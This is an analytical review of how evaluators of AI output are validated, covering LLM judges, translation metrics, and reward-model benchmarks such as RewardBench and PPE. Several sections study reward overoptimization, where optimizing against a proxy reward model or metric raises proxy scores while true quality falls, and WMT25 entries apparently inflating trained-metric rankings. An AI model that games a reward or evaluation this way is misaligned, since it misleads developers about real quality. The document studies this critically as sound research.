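One reasonable defence of majority labels is that many decisions are binary, since a platform must either keep a comment or remove it. This defence succeeds in some cases. If the platform's rules say that three moderators vote on each reported comment and the majority decides, then a judge should predict the forced-choice majority. K would be the better judge of the comment above, and the moderators' unspoken doubts would be irrelevant. A single label also makes sense when a question has one correct answer, such as whether a chatbot quoted the right refund period. Guerdan and colleagues accept that majority labels are well motivated in this second case.

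But a binary decision doesn't always require a binary label. The platform still needs a rule for turning people's opinions into a decision, and that rule is a policy choice. A children's website might remove a comment if more than 20% of people would accept calling it toxic, so J and K would both remove the example. A news archive might require more than 80%, so both would keep it. The two judges differ only for thresholds between 30% and 70%. A developer who collects response sets can therefore check whether the choice of judge depends on the threshold.

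Even when the majority is the right target, a few ratings may not identify it. In the simulations, decisions based on one rating per item differed from those based on the whole population of raters for 30% of items. Using three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than changing the agreement measure did.

High agreement with a majority can also hide failures on the items that matter most. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) examines benchmarks made of sentence pairs, in which one sentence is supposed to be more acceptable than the other. Benchmark builders want to find faulty pairs, where people don't support the intended answer. On BLiMP, an English benchmark, language models asked to choose the better sentence agreed with the human majority on 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs, compared with 93.4% for a panel of five people.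 But the models almost always chose the intended answer, so they missed many of the faulty pairs. When models instead rated each sentence separately from 1 to 5, they found more of the faulty pairs (38% to 52% on BLiMP) but also produced more false alarms.

### Expert opinions of long research reports

Changing the question has an especially large effect when the output is long and has many qualities to judge. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, studied ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark for AI systems that answer computer science questions with reports citing the research literature. A judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, gives each report four scores, which the benchmark averages:

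- answer recall, the share of expected points that the report covers
- answer relevance, the share of paragraphs that address the question
- citation precision, the share of citations that support their claims
- citation recall, the share of claims that have full support from their citations

Five experts read sets of three reports from six systems and ranked the reports in each set by overall preference. Each set took 45 to 50 minutes. Each set was ranked by two of the experts, which gave 600 pairs of reports with two opinions each. The experts agreed with each other on 55.0% of pairs, counting ties as a separate answer, and the benchmark's average score agreed with them on 51.6%. By this standard, the benchmark is almost as good as another expert.

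The Kendall correlation between the benchmark's and the experts' rankings of whole systems was 0.40. It rose to 0.70 without Elicit, whose reports the experts rated lower than the benchmark did. The researchers had reformatted all the reports to look alike, which may have put Elicit at a disadvantage. That is a plausible reason for excluding it, but the researchers found this reason after seeing the disagreement, and five systems give only ten pairs to compare.

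Hwang and colleagues then asked four of the experts to rate the separate qualities as well, on 20 questions close to their own fields. This gave 60 pairs of reports.

| Benchmark score | Agreement with overall preference | Agreement with expert ratings of the same quality |
|---|---|---|
| Answer recall | 25.0% | 58.3% |
| Answer relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% |
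| Average of all four | 65.0% | 66.7% |

The answer recall score agrees fairly well with experts' opinions of how much a report covers, even though it looks useless when judged by overall preference. A developer who checked it only against preferences might discard it, or tune it to predict something other than coverage. The gap of 33 percentage points is unlikely to be chance, even with 60 pairs. Agreement on citation precision didn't improve, perhaps because the experts and the judge were checking different claims. When Hwang and colleagues had them check the same claims in a follow-up, agreement was 75% for citation precision and 69% for citation recall.

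The choice of expert may matter too. Hwang and colleagues asked five experts to write questions about topics they knew very well and to assess the answers. The benchmark's average score agreed with the experts' preferences on 57.3% of these 75 pairs, compared with 65.0% for questions that were only close to the experts' fields. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the judge resembles a general researcher more than a specialist. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the 7.7-point difference is smaller than its standard error of about 8 points, and the questions, one of the systems and the group of experts also differed between the two comparisons.

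Individual experts also had different priorities. One preferred reports that were relevant and covered the expected points, while another gave much more weight to whether the citations supported the claims. An average of their preferences may match neither expert's. Changing the judge to other models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI made little difference, and overall agreement stayed between 51.5% and 57.1%.

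### Agreement among judges

Developers sometimes compare automated judges with one another instead of with people, and treat agreement as a sign of accuracy. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) argue in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* that judges may agree because they give higher scores for the same surface features, such as professional formatting and a confident tone.

Thirty-two language models each completed 100 writing tasks. Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each scored every text 11 times at different temperatures, which control how random a model's output is, for a total of 105,600 evaluations. The judges ranked the 32 models almost identically, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.99. Their scores for individual texts had an average Pearson correlation of 0.72. Averaging over many texts can produce this gap by itself, so the gap isn't evidence of shared surface preferences.

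A second experiment tests the idea more directly. Before scoring a text, each judge had to write down relevant subject knowledge and its own possible biases, then create a scoring guide for that task. The correlation between judges fell from 0.64 to 0.43 for texts by DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.67 to 0.53 for texts by Qwen3-235B. Song and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign of shallow agreement in the original scores.

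One text was a pitch to investors for a tutoring company in China, where the government had banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects in 2021. Gemini first gave it 9.9 out of 10 and Claude 9.3, and both praised its professional presentation. After the judges wrote down background knowledge about the subject, Claude lowered its score to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, while Gemini stayed at 9.9. The first scores agreed because both judges had missed the same serious problem.

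The fall in correlation is harder to generalize from, because a longer and more complicated task could also make judges' scores noisier. Song and colleagues reply that noise would reduce agreement everywhere, but correlations rose by 0.22 for education texts and 0.27 for academic ones. However, each subject had only 12 to 19 tasks. With 15 tasks, a correlation of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.17, so changes of this size could easily be due to chance.

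Song and colleagues also varied how much of the scoring guide the judges shared. When each judge wrote its own guide, the average correlation was 0.24. When all of them used the same five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity) but wrote their own criteria, it rose to 0.62. They conclude that the structure of the guide accounts for about 62% of the agreement, since the rise of 0.38 is about 62% of 0.62. This is a good reason not to compare agreement figures from studies with different scoring guides, but it doesn't show that the agreement is superficial. If one judge scores a horror story for suspense and another for historical accuracy, they will disagree even if both are right, and common headings make them measure the same things.

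Song and colleagues acknowledge that the study can't show whether the new scores are more accurate, because it has no human ratings. Other evidence on shared preferences is mixed. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks, with about 541,000 judgements. Two judges gave very consistent answers when asked again, with a reliability above 0.95, but were strongly biased by the order of the answers they saw. Some judges moved by as much as 14 places in the ranking between benchmarks. Yet the bias towards longer answers was tiny for all 21, below 0.011, so a shared preference for length is unlikely to explain much of their agreement, at least under the one set of instructions tested. Testing for a shared preference for formatting or a confident tone would require texts that differ in polish but not in substance, along with ratings from people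 who know the subject.

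## Experiments that optimize against a validated evaluator

To test whether an evaluator fails under optimization, researchers optimize outputs against it and then measure the quality of those outputs another way. In translation, they can ask human raters. Most experiments with reward models use a larger reward model or an answer key instead.

### Translations picked by a metric

A translation system normally outputs something close to its model's most probable translation. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) tested using a metric to choose the output instead. The system generated up to 200 candidate translations of each sentence, then selected one by reranking or minimum Bayes risk decoding. Reranking works like best-of-n sampling, using a metric that needs no reference translation. Minimum Bayes risk decoding uses a metric that does need a reference. It scores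 each candidate against all the others as if they were references, then selects the one with the best average score. With 50 candidates, that takes about 2,500 comparisons per sentence.

For most ways of generating candidates, both methods scored far above the ordinary system on the trained metric COMET. But with the larger translation models, scores on the simpler metrics BLEU and chrF fell as the number of candidates grew. Human ratings mostly supported the trained metrics, since people usually rated the metric-selected translations higher than the ordinary ones. However, the system with the best score on a trained metric wasn't always the one that people rated highest, so these validated metrics were less reliable for comparing selection methods than for showing that selection helped.

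Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warn in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that their automatic ranking, AutoRank, may favour systems that use metrics to re-rank candidate translations. For most language pairs, AutoRank averages scores from three trained metrics and two LLM judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A. The WMT organisers included the judges partly to offset the advantage of systems optimized for trained metrics, but some teams had used the same judging prompt as a reward in training.

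This table shows how far the two kinds of evaluator can diverge, using the positions of three of the 42 English-to-Czech systems on each. In the last column, 1 is best and 42 is worst.

| System | XCOMET | MetricX | CometKiwi | GPT-4.1 judge | Command A judge | AutoRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8th | 4th | 9th | 1st | 2nd | 3.4 |
| Laniqo | 2nd | 6th | 5th | 30th | 30th | 8.6 |
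| Claude 4 | 17th | 22nd | 18th | 9th | 8th | 8.8 |

Laniqo, a competition entry with nine billion parameters, ranks near the top on all three trained metrics but 30th according to both judges. AutoRank puts it just ahead of Claude 4, which does well with the judges and poorly on the trained metrics. Laniqo's rankings could mean that it picked its translations with a trained metric, or that it has real strengths that both judges miss. The judges probably didn't cause the gap by favouring their own translations, because Command A ranks GPT-4.1's Czech translations higher than GPT-4.1 does.

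Shy-hunyuan-MT, which ranks first for Czech on AutoRank, shows a milder version of the same pattern. For Egyptian Arabic, it is first or joint first on every trained metric but seventh according to both judges. It is 21st of 35 for Bhojpuri, where WMT used only a variant of chrF because it didn't trust the other evaluators. That drop could also mean the system is weak in Bhojpuri or that the chrF variant is a poor measure.

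Human ratings replace AutoRank for about 18 systems per language pair. Lavie and colleagues found that the GPT-4.1 judge ranked systems well and that a newer MetricX fell behind chrF. This suggests that the human ranking was closer to the judge's than to the trained metrics', as expected if optimization had inflated the trained metrics' scores. But these results average over all systems, so they don't isolate the effect of re-ranking. For systems outside the 18, AutoRank is the final result, and a system with inflated scores can take another's place in the human evaluation.

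### A reward model in place of the raters

Collecting human ratings throughout a long optimization run is too expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as true quality. A language model wrote pairs of answers, and the gold model chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these choices and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized answers against a proxy, as a developer would, and scored the results with the gold model.

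They used two methods of optimization. One was best-of-n sampling. The other was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that repeatedly adjusts a language model so that its answers earn a higher reward. To measure how far either method had moved the model from its starting point, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over answers from the optimized model, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become. For best-of-n it is

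KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which gives 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

In both cases the proxy's score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α controls the early gain, and β controls how quickly further optimization erodes it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions held when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

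The formulas imply that net harm is a greater risk with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n sampling. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If quality peaks at n = 100, returning to the starting level would take about five million answers per prompt, so in practice a developer would stop long before doing net harm. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at 2.7 times that distance. Training can reach that distance because each update builds on the last and KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

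However, KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two methods, because reinforcement learning needed far more of it for the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the methods looked similar, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

Larger proxies and more training data led to better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues also examined whether ordinary validation predicts how well a proxy withstands optimization. They expected two proxies with the same test error to do equally well, regardless of size or amount of training data, and found weak evidence for this.

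Validation can mislead partly because the evaluator is less accurate on the new answers that optimization produces. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, collected the answers that a language model wrote during reinforcement learning. They separated answers made up entirely of word choices that the proxy's training data supports from answers with at least one choice outside it. They then paired each answer with one from the original model and measured how often the proxy and gold models preferred the same one. The two models agreed on 75.9% of pairs in the first group, about the same as on the proxy's test set, but on only 58.1% in the second. The second group also grew as training went on. If it made up half of all answers, overall agreement would fall to 67%, and the test set accuracy would not reflect the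 decline. The gold model is also a reward model, so some of the disagreement on unusual answers may come from its own errors.

### How much noise to simulate

Unlike a gold model, which gives the same answer every time, people are inconsistent. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) simulates this inconsistency in a cheaper substitute for human feedback. The substitute uses 13 simulated annotators, made from three OpenAI language models with different prompts, and during training it also flips 25% of their choices at random.

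The experiment compared three sources of feedback by training reward models on each and optimizing against them. With human feedback, and with a noisy simulation that used 13 simulated annotators and random label flips, the share of answers preferred to those of a fixed reference model rose and then fell. With a single GPT-4 prompt, it only rose. Before the random flips, the 13 simulated annotators and the single prompt each agreed with the majority of three people about 65% of the time, compared with 66% for a human annotator. The single prompt therefore passed an ordinary agreement test but failed to predict the results with human feedback. It made best-of-1,024 look much better than PPO, whereas PPO was better with human feedback.

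The random flips caused most of the decline in the simulation. Dubois and colleagues tried flipping 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of choices and adopted 25% because it was the lowest level they tested that produced overoptimization. This fitted the simulation to the result it was supposed to reproduce. The simulation therefore shows that random noise can cause such a decline, but not that it caused the decline with human feedback.

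Their own measurements give some reason to doubt that noise caused the decline with human feedback. They calculated how often one annotation differs from the majority of three others. The rate was 0.35 for people, 0.26 for the simulated annotators without flips and 0.43 with 25% flips, so the simulation with flips was noisier than people. A rough model in which each annotator picks the more popular answer 80% of the time reproduces the 0.26. Flipping a quarter of the choices reduces the 80% to 65% and raises the rate to 0.43, which also matches. In this model, flipping about 11% of the choices would give the human rate of 0.35, but the simulation showed no overoptimization with 17.5% flips. The decline may therefore have had another cause, such as mistakes that many annotators share.

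AlpacaFarm did pass a broader test. For the six models that Dubois and colleagues trained themselves, the ranking from simulated training and evaluation had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the ranking from human feedback. But the simulator's realistic noise, which made it better than the single GPT-4 prompt for studying training methods, made it worse for training a model to release. A model trained with PPO on the noisy feedback won 43% of human comparisons with the reference model, slightly less than the 44% it would have won without that training. Training on feedback from the GPT-4 prompt gave 50%, and training on human feedback gave 55%.

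Later researchers kept the 25% setting. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, justify it by noting that human annotators often disagree about 25% of the time or more. But disagreement rates differ from error rates. If two annotators each make independent mistakes on 15% of pairs, they disagree on about 25% of them (2 × 0.15 × 0.85). If they each make mistakes on 25% of pairs, they disagree on 37.5%, which is near the top of the 25% to 40% range implied by the studies that Coste and colleagues cite. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, followed Coste and colleagues and mislabelled 25% of their own data.

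Adding noise affects the size of the results more than their direction. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models and combined their scores cautiously, for instance by using the lowest. With best-of-n sampling, this improved final quality over a single reward model by up to about 30% without noise and 75% with noise. Miao and colleagues' method prevented overoptimization both with and without noise. Because both teams included noise-free runs, their main conclusions don't depend on AlpacaFarm's setting.

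The greater weakness is that random flips don't favour any particular kind of answer, whereas human annotators do. In AlpacaFarm's data, annotators chose the longer answer 62% of the time and an answer containing a list 69% of the time. If this is a bias and not a sign of quality, five reward models trained on the same labels will all learn it, and comparing their scores won't expose it. Dai and colleagues raise a similar concern about groups of reward models that make the same errors on unfamiliar answers. A method that performs well in a simulation with 25% random noise may therefore be much less effective against biases that human annotators share.

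### Accuracy as a forecast of the outcome

Developers usually validate a reward model by its accuracy on preference pairs. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well accuracy predicts the result of optimization. They trained ten versions of one reward model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each version served as the gold model in turn, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairings. For each pairing they calculated

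outcome = (gain from optimizing the proxy) / (gain from optimizing the gold model)

with the gold model measuring both gains. An outcome of 1 means that using the proxy cost nothing.

Wen and colleagues measured accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark for reward models. The Pearson correlation between accuracy and the outcome was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO. They call the relationship weak, which seems too harsh for 0.75. But accuracy accounts for only 57% of the variation in outcomes for best-of-n and 41% for PPO (the squares of the correlations), and some proxies with similar accuracy had very different outcomes. The 90 pairings also all come from the same ten models, so they provide less evidence than 90 independent pairings would.

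Wen and colleagues then worked out what accuracy would imply if a proxy's score were simply the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. They solved the equations numerically, but there is also an exact solution. If A is the accuracy, the fraction of the proxy's score gain that is real is

sin²(π(A − ½))

| Accuracy | Real fraction of the gain |
|---|---|
| 65% | 21% |
| 75% | 50% |
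| 90% | 90% |

A reward model that orders three pairs in four correctly would thus deliver half of the improvement its scores predict. Under these assumptions, a developer would need to know only the model's accuracy. The experiments didn't follow the curve, however. With one version as the gold model, quality hardly fell as optimization continued, but with another it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, even where the accuracies were similar. Independent normal noise can't make quality fall, so the proxies' errors must have included something else.

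The best test pairs for measuring accuracy also depended on the optimization method. Accuracy best predicted the outcome of best-of-n when the pairs compared middling answers with poor ones, whereas pairs of good and middling answers worked better for PPO. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO optimizes more aggressively and so produces more answers at the top of the range, where the proxy's mistakes matter more. In mathematics, accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.61 with the best-of-n outcome but only 0.15 with the PPO outcome.

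They recommend collecting more answers per prompt, but the benefit in their data was small. Going from two answers to five raised the correlation between accuracy and outcome from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n, and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Both increases are smaller than the standard deviation of the two-answer results. All ten reward models came from the same base model and differed only in how many labels were wrong. Reward models trained by different companies on different data probably vary more in the kinds of mistakes they make, which would make accuracy a less reliable predictor of outcome.

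### Comparing benchmark designs

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied which kind of benchmark best predicts how a reward model performs under optimization. They used 14 reward models released by other teams and worked mainly with mathematics problems, because they could check solutions against an answer key.

As their validation target they defined a "degree of overoptimization", γ. A language model wrote 1,024 solutions to each of 500 problems. For increasing values of n, the reward model picked the best of n solutions, and the researchers recorded how many of its picks were correct. They fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula to the results, giving a curve g. A second curve, f, shows the improvement when the answer key makes the choice. Then

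γ = ∫|f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫f(x) dx

where x is the distance from the original model and the integrals run over the whole range tested. A γ of 0 means that the reward model chooses as well as the answer key. A γ of 1 typically means that it does no better than picking a solution at random. Among the 14 models, γ ranged from 0.42 to 0.99. Despite its name, γ doesn't require quality to fall at any point. A reward model with random scores would never make the solutions worse than average, but its γ would be about 1.

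Measuring γ takes more than 500,000 solutions per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a smaller benchmark that would predict it. They tried 16 designs, which varied in where the correct and incorrect solutions came from, how many there were and how the benchmark counted a success. Some designs measure the share of correct–incorrect pairs that the reward model orders correctly. Others count a problem as a success only if every correct solution scores higher than every incorrect one. On a problem with three correct and three incorrect solutions, a reward model that misorders one of the nine pairs gets 89% under the first rule and zero under the second.

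The table shows eight of the designs. The r² values are squared correlations between the reward models' benchmark scores and each target. The PPO values come from the scores that Kim and colleagues list for the ten reward models they used to train MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, a language model specialized in mathematics.

| Design | Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | Rule | r² with γ | r² with PPO |
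|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 by a person | 1 by an early GPT-4 | one pair | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| K | 3 styles of a GPT-4o solution | 3 styles of a GPT-4o solution | share of pairs | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| H | 1 rewritten by GPT-4o | 1 by a random model | one pair | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| N | 1 rewritten by GPT-4o | 9 by random models | share of pairs | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| P | 3 by random models | 3 by random models | share of pairs | 0.89 | 0.83 |
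| J | 1 rewritten by GPT-4o | 3 by random models | all or nothing | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| M | 1 rewritten by GPT-4o | 9 by random models | all or nothing | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| O | 3 by random models | 3 by random models | all or nothing | 0.94 | 0.74 |

Design A copies the mathematics part of RewardBench and predicts almost nothing. Its correct solutions are much shorter than its incorrect ones, so a reward model can score well by favoring shorter ones. One small reward model from OpenAssistant scored 95.1% on design A. When Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the human solutions step by step and changed nothing else, the model's score fell to 20.2%, below the 50% expected from guessing. It was also the worst of the 14 reward models at picking MetaMATH's solutions. More pairs of the same kind would not have exposed this weakness, so it is a clear case of target overfitting.

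Drawing the incorrect solutions from many models also helped. In the two designs that used a single source, r² with γ was 0.50 and 0.68, compared with 0.82 for design H. Rewording one solution in three styles, as in design K, was a poor substitute for solutions from different models. Kim and colleagues also tried design P's approach on code and safety questions with nine reward models. For code, it predicted best-of-16 results better than RewardBench or RM-Bench, the benchmark that design K imitates. For safety, its r² was not statistically significant, although the Spearman correlation was above 0.6.

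### Whether the best match was a Goodhart effect

Design O matches γ more closely than design P does, but it predicts the PPO results less well, with an r² of 0.74 against 0.83. Kim and colleagues interpret this as Goodhart's law, arguing that designing benchmarks to track γ helps up to a point, after which a closer match makes them worse at predicting real performance. Their advice that developers use γ as a tool and not as a goal is sensible, but the evidence that a closer match worsens prediction is weak.

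Kim and colleagues compared 16 benchmark designs without optimizing any of them against γ, which is at most a mild form of selection. The supposed decline also depends heavily on design P. The other five designs with an r² above 0.8 against γ have values between 0.67 and 0.74 against PPO, with no clear trend.

A simpler explanation is that design O closely reproduces γ, and γ itself predicts PPO results imperfectly. Because γ is measured with best-of-n sampling, it is almost the same thing as best-of-n performance. Across the 14 reward models, γ has an r² of 0.99 with best-of-64 accuracy on the same problems, but only 0.75 with the PPO results. A benchmark that reproduced γ perfectly would therefore also have an r² of 0.75 with the PPO results. Design O has 0.74, so no Goodhart effect is needed to explain its result.

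The scoring rule also differs. Designs O and P use the same solutions, but O is all-or-nothing and P counts pairs. The all-or-nothing rule resembles best-of-n, which fails if an incorrect solution gets the top score, however well the reward model ranks the rest. PPO learns from the scores of all the solutions a model writes, so a measure that gives credit for partly correct rankings may suit it better. Kim and colleagues offer much the same explanation. The nine-solution designs also fit it, since N does slightly better than M on PPO. If this is the cause, the problem is the change of use from best-of-n to PPO rather than too close a match.

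The difference may also be due to chance. With ten reward models, the approximate 95% intervals are very wide:

| Design | r² with PPO | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| O | 0.74 | 0.26 to 0.93 |
| P | 0.83 | 0.44 to 0.96 |

Both designs score the same reward models, so their errors are related and overlapping intervals don't establish whether the designs differ. Williams's test, which compares two correlations that share a variable, accounts for this and gives a p-value of about 0.34, so a gap this large would not be unusual if the designs were equally good. The estimates against γ use all 14 reward models but are also uncertain, with intervals of 0.83 to 0.98 for O and 0.69 to 0.97 for P.

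The ten models trained with PPO scored close together, solving between 130 and 151 of the 500 problems. If the one trained with Skywork's process reward model had solved 152 problems instead of 147, r² would have been 0.84 for O and 0.86 for P, and the gap would have nearly disappeared. The sampling error of a single score is about ten problems, although the models share part of that error because they attempted the same problems. Kim and colleagues also ran PPO on Llama 3 8B with nine reward models, and the gap there is smaller, with an r² of 0.78 for O and 0.82 for P.

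If the true correlations are the ones observed with MetaMATH, researchers would need about 29 reward models to have an even chance of finding a statistically significant difference between the two designs. Each model would need at least one PPO run, and preferably several to reduce noise. To separate the effect of the scoring rule from the effect of how closely a design matches γ, researchers would also have to vary the match while keeping the rule fixed.

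## Benchmarks validated by correlation with downstream results

Kim and colleagues could score their experiments with an answer key because they used mathematics problems. Open-ended chat has no answer key, so the nearest equivalent is to train a chatbot with each reward model and ask people which chatbot they prefer. That costs too much to repeat for every new reward model, so benchmark developers do it for a small set and look for a score that is easier to compute and correlates with the outcome. Other developers then rely on that score for reward models that nobody has tested in training.

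### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* to build a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). One part of PPE contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena. In each vote, a user chose between answers from two of 20 chat models. The other part contains 2,555 prompts with checkable answers from five existing benchmarks, along with 32 sampled answers to each prompt. Frick and colleagues calculated seven metrics on the votes and five on the checkable answers.

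The validation target was human preference among nine versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, each trained with a different reward model. The original Llama model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The answer that a reward model scored highest became the preferred one, and another answer, from a randomly drawn rank, became the rejected one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then made the preferred answers more probable relative to the rejected ones. Unlike PPO, DPO as used here generates no new answers during training. Chatbot Arena users compared the resulting models without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes in six days.

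The table shows the resulting Arena scores alongside two of the PPE metrics. Both metrics cover only hard prompts and come from *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, a summary by LMArena, the organization behind Chatbot Arena. Accuracy is the share of individual votes that the reward model predicts correctly. The Spearman column shows how well the reward model ranks the 20 chat models overall.

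| Reward model | Accuracy | Spearman | Arena score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
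| Nemotron 340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

Llama scored 1178 before this training, so four of the nine reward models produced no improvement. The largest of them, Nemotron, came last. The best and worst trained models were 44 points apart, so the best would beat the worst in about 56% of comparisons.

In this table, the Arena score has a Pearson correlation of 0.71 with accuracy and −0.05 with the Spearman column. Frick and colleagues found the same contrast in their full analysis, where accuracy was the best predictor and both rank correlations were nearly useless. Skywork Gemma 27B ranks the 20 chat models better than any other reward model in the table but is the worst at predicting single votes. Training uses scores for single answers, so being good at ranking whole models may not help. LMArena therefore suggests accuracy for choosing a reward model to train with, and Spearman correlation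 for choosing a judge to rank models.

Frick and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.77 between PPE and the training outcomes. RewardBench's correlation with those outcomes was negative across the nine reward models tested. However, they had picked popular, recent models that already did well on RewardBench, so the range of scores was narrow. If the true correlation among such models were 0.3, a sample of nine would still show a negative correlation about 22% of the time. The result is a good reason not to choose between leading reward models by their RewardBench scores, but it doesn't establish that a higher score makes the outcome worse.

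### How much of PPE's result could be chance

With nine data points, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.22 to 0.95, even before allowing for the number of metrics that Frick and colleagues tried. There are 74 combinations of metric and domain, because seven metrics apply to seven categories of votes and five apply to five correctness benchmarks. The earlier calculation found that the best of 144 useless evaluators on nine systems typically reaches a correlation of 0.80, but there would be 144 combinations only if all 12 metrics applied in all 12 domains.

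If all 74 metrics had no predictive value and were independent of each other, at least one would reach 0.77 about 43% of the time. But the metrics overlap heavily, because a reward model that is accurate on easy prompts is usually accurate on hard ones too. If they are equivalent to about 12 independent metrics, the probability falls to 9%. For a single metric chosen in advance, it would be under 1%. Accuracy was already the usual way to evaluate reward models, so the lower figures are probably closer to the truth, and the finding that accuracy has some predictive value is fairly credible. The rankings of the other metrics and of the domains are much less credible.

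The correlation also depends on the two Athene reward models, whose developers include four of PPE's authors. Without these two models, the correlation between accuracy and Arena score in the table falls from 0.71 to 0.28. Removing the two best performers lowers most correlations because it narrows the range of scores, as removing outlying translation systems did at WMT. Still, a developer choosing among the other seven models would have learned little from their accuracy.

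Frick and colleagues then combined each reward model's scores on six prompt categories into a single value, which they varied from its lowest category score to its highest. The correlation with downstream results peaked at 0.80 for a value near the lowest score. They suggest that a language model can exploit any domain in which the reward model is weak. This explanation fits PPO better than their own experiment, where the model learned from a fixed set of answers and had little opportunity to search for weaknesses. They also chose the peak using the same nine outcomes, so it needs to be tested on other reward models.

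Sampling error in the votes is a smaller concern. Each Arena score has a standard error of about five points, compared with a standard deviation of 17 between the nine models. That standard error doesn't include random variation between training runs, though, because each reward model's score comes from one trained model.

The votes may also partly reflect length and style. PPE includes a baseline that picks the longer answer, and it predicts 59.8% of the votes on hard prompts, a higher share than three of the nine reward models predict. On the checkable answers its accuracy is 46%, worse than guessing. When Frick and colleagues used Arena scores adjusted for style, the correlations fell slightly for the vote metrics and didn't change for the correctness metrics. Some of PPE's predictive power thus seems to come from style preferences that the reward models share with Arena's users.

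### RewardBench 2 and the change from best-of-n to PPO

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) compared the benchmark scores of many more reward models with their performance in two downstream uses. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains, including factuality, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, a reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users, which prevents overlap with the downstream evaluations that could inflate the correlation.

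In the best-of-n test, an open eight-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven evaluations, and each reward model picked one. Across 113 reward models, the RewardBench 2 score had a correlation of 0.87 with the average result on the seven evaluations. The 95% interval would be 0.82 to 0.91 if the reward models were independent. Malik and colleagues trained some as variants of others, so the true uncertainty is larger, but the evidence is still far stronger than it would be with nine data points.

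They then trained the same Tulu model by PPO with 17 of the reward models. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 over nine tasks, and a version trained by DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3. Poor reward models gave poor results, but reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 all brought the Tulu model to about the level of the DPO version if they suited the training set-up. Within that range, a higher benchmark score gave almost no benefit.

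Matching the reward model to the training set-up mattered more. PPO results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different model family than the model being trained, or had learned from different kinds of prompts than PPO used. This happened with some of the top scorers on RewardBench 2. The benchmark worked well in the best-of-n test, where the same Tulu model wrote the answers, so a mismatch does much more harm in PPO than in picking from a fixed set of answers. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of downloading the reward model.

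The high correlation with best-of-n is unsurprising because best-of-n resembles the benchmark's own task of choosing one answer from four, whereas PPO uses the reward model to train a policy. Malik and colleagues found that other reward model benchmarks also predict best-of-n results well and PPO results poorly. Their PPO results probably understate the differences between reward models, because they report the best checkpoint from each reward model's runs. A reward model that improves the policy at first and harms it later would look as good as one that keeps improving it.

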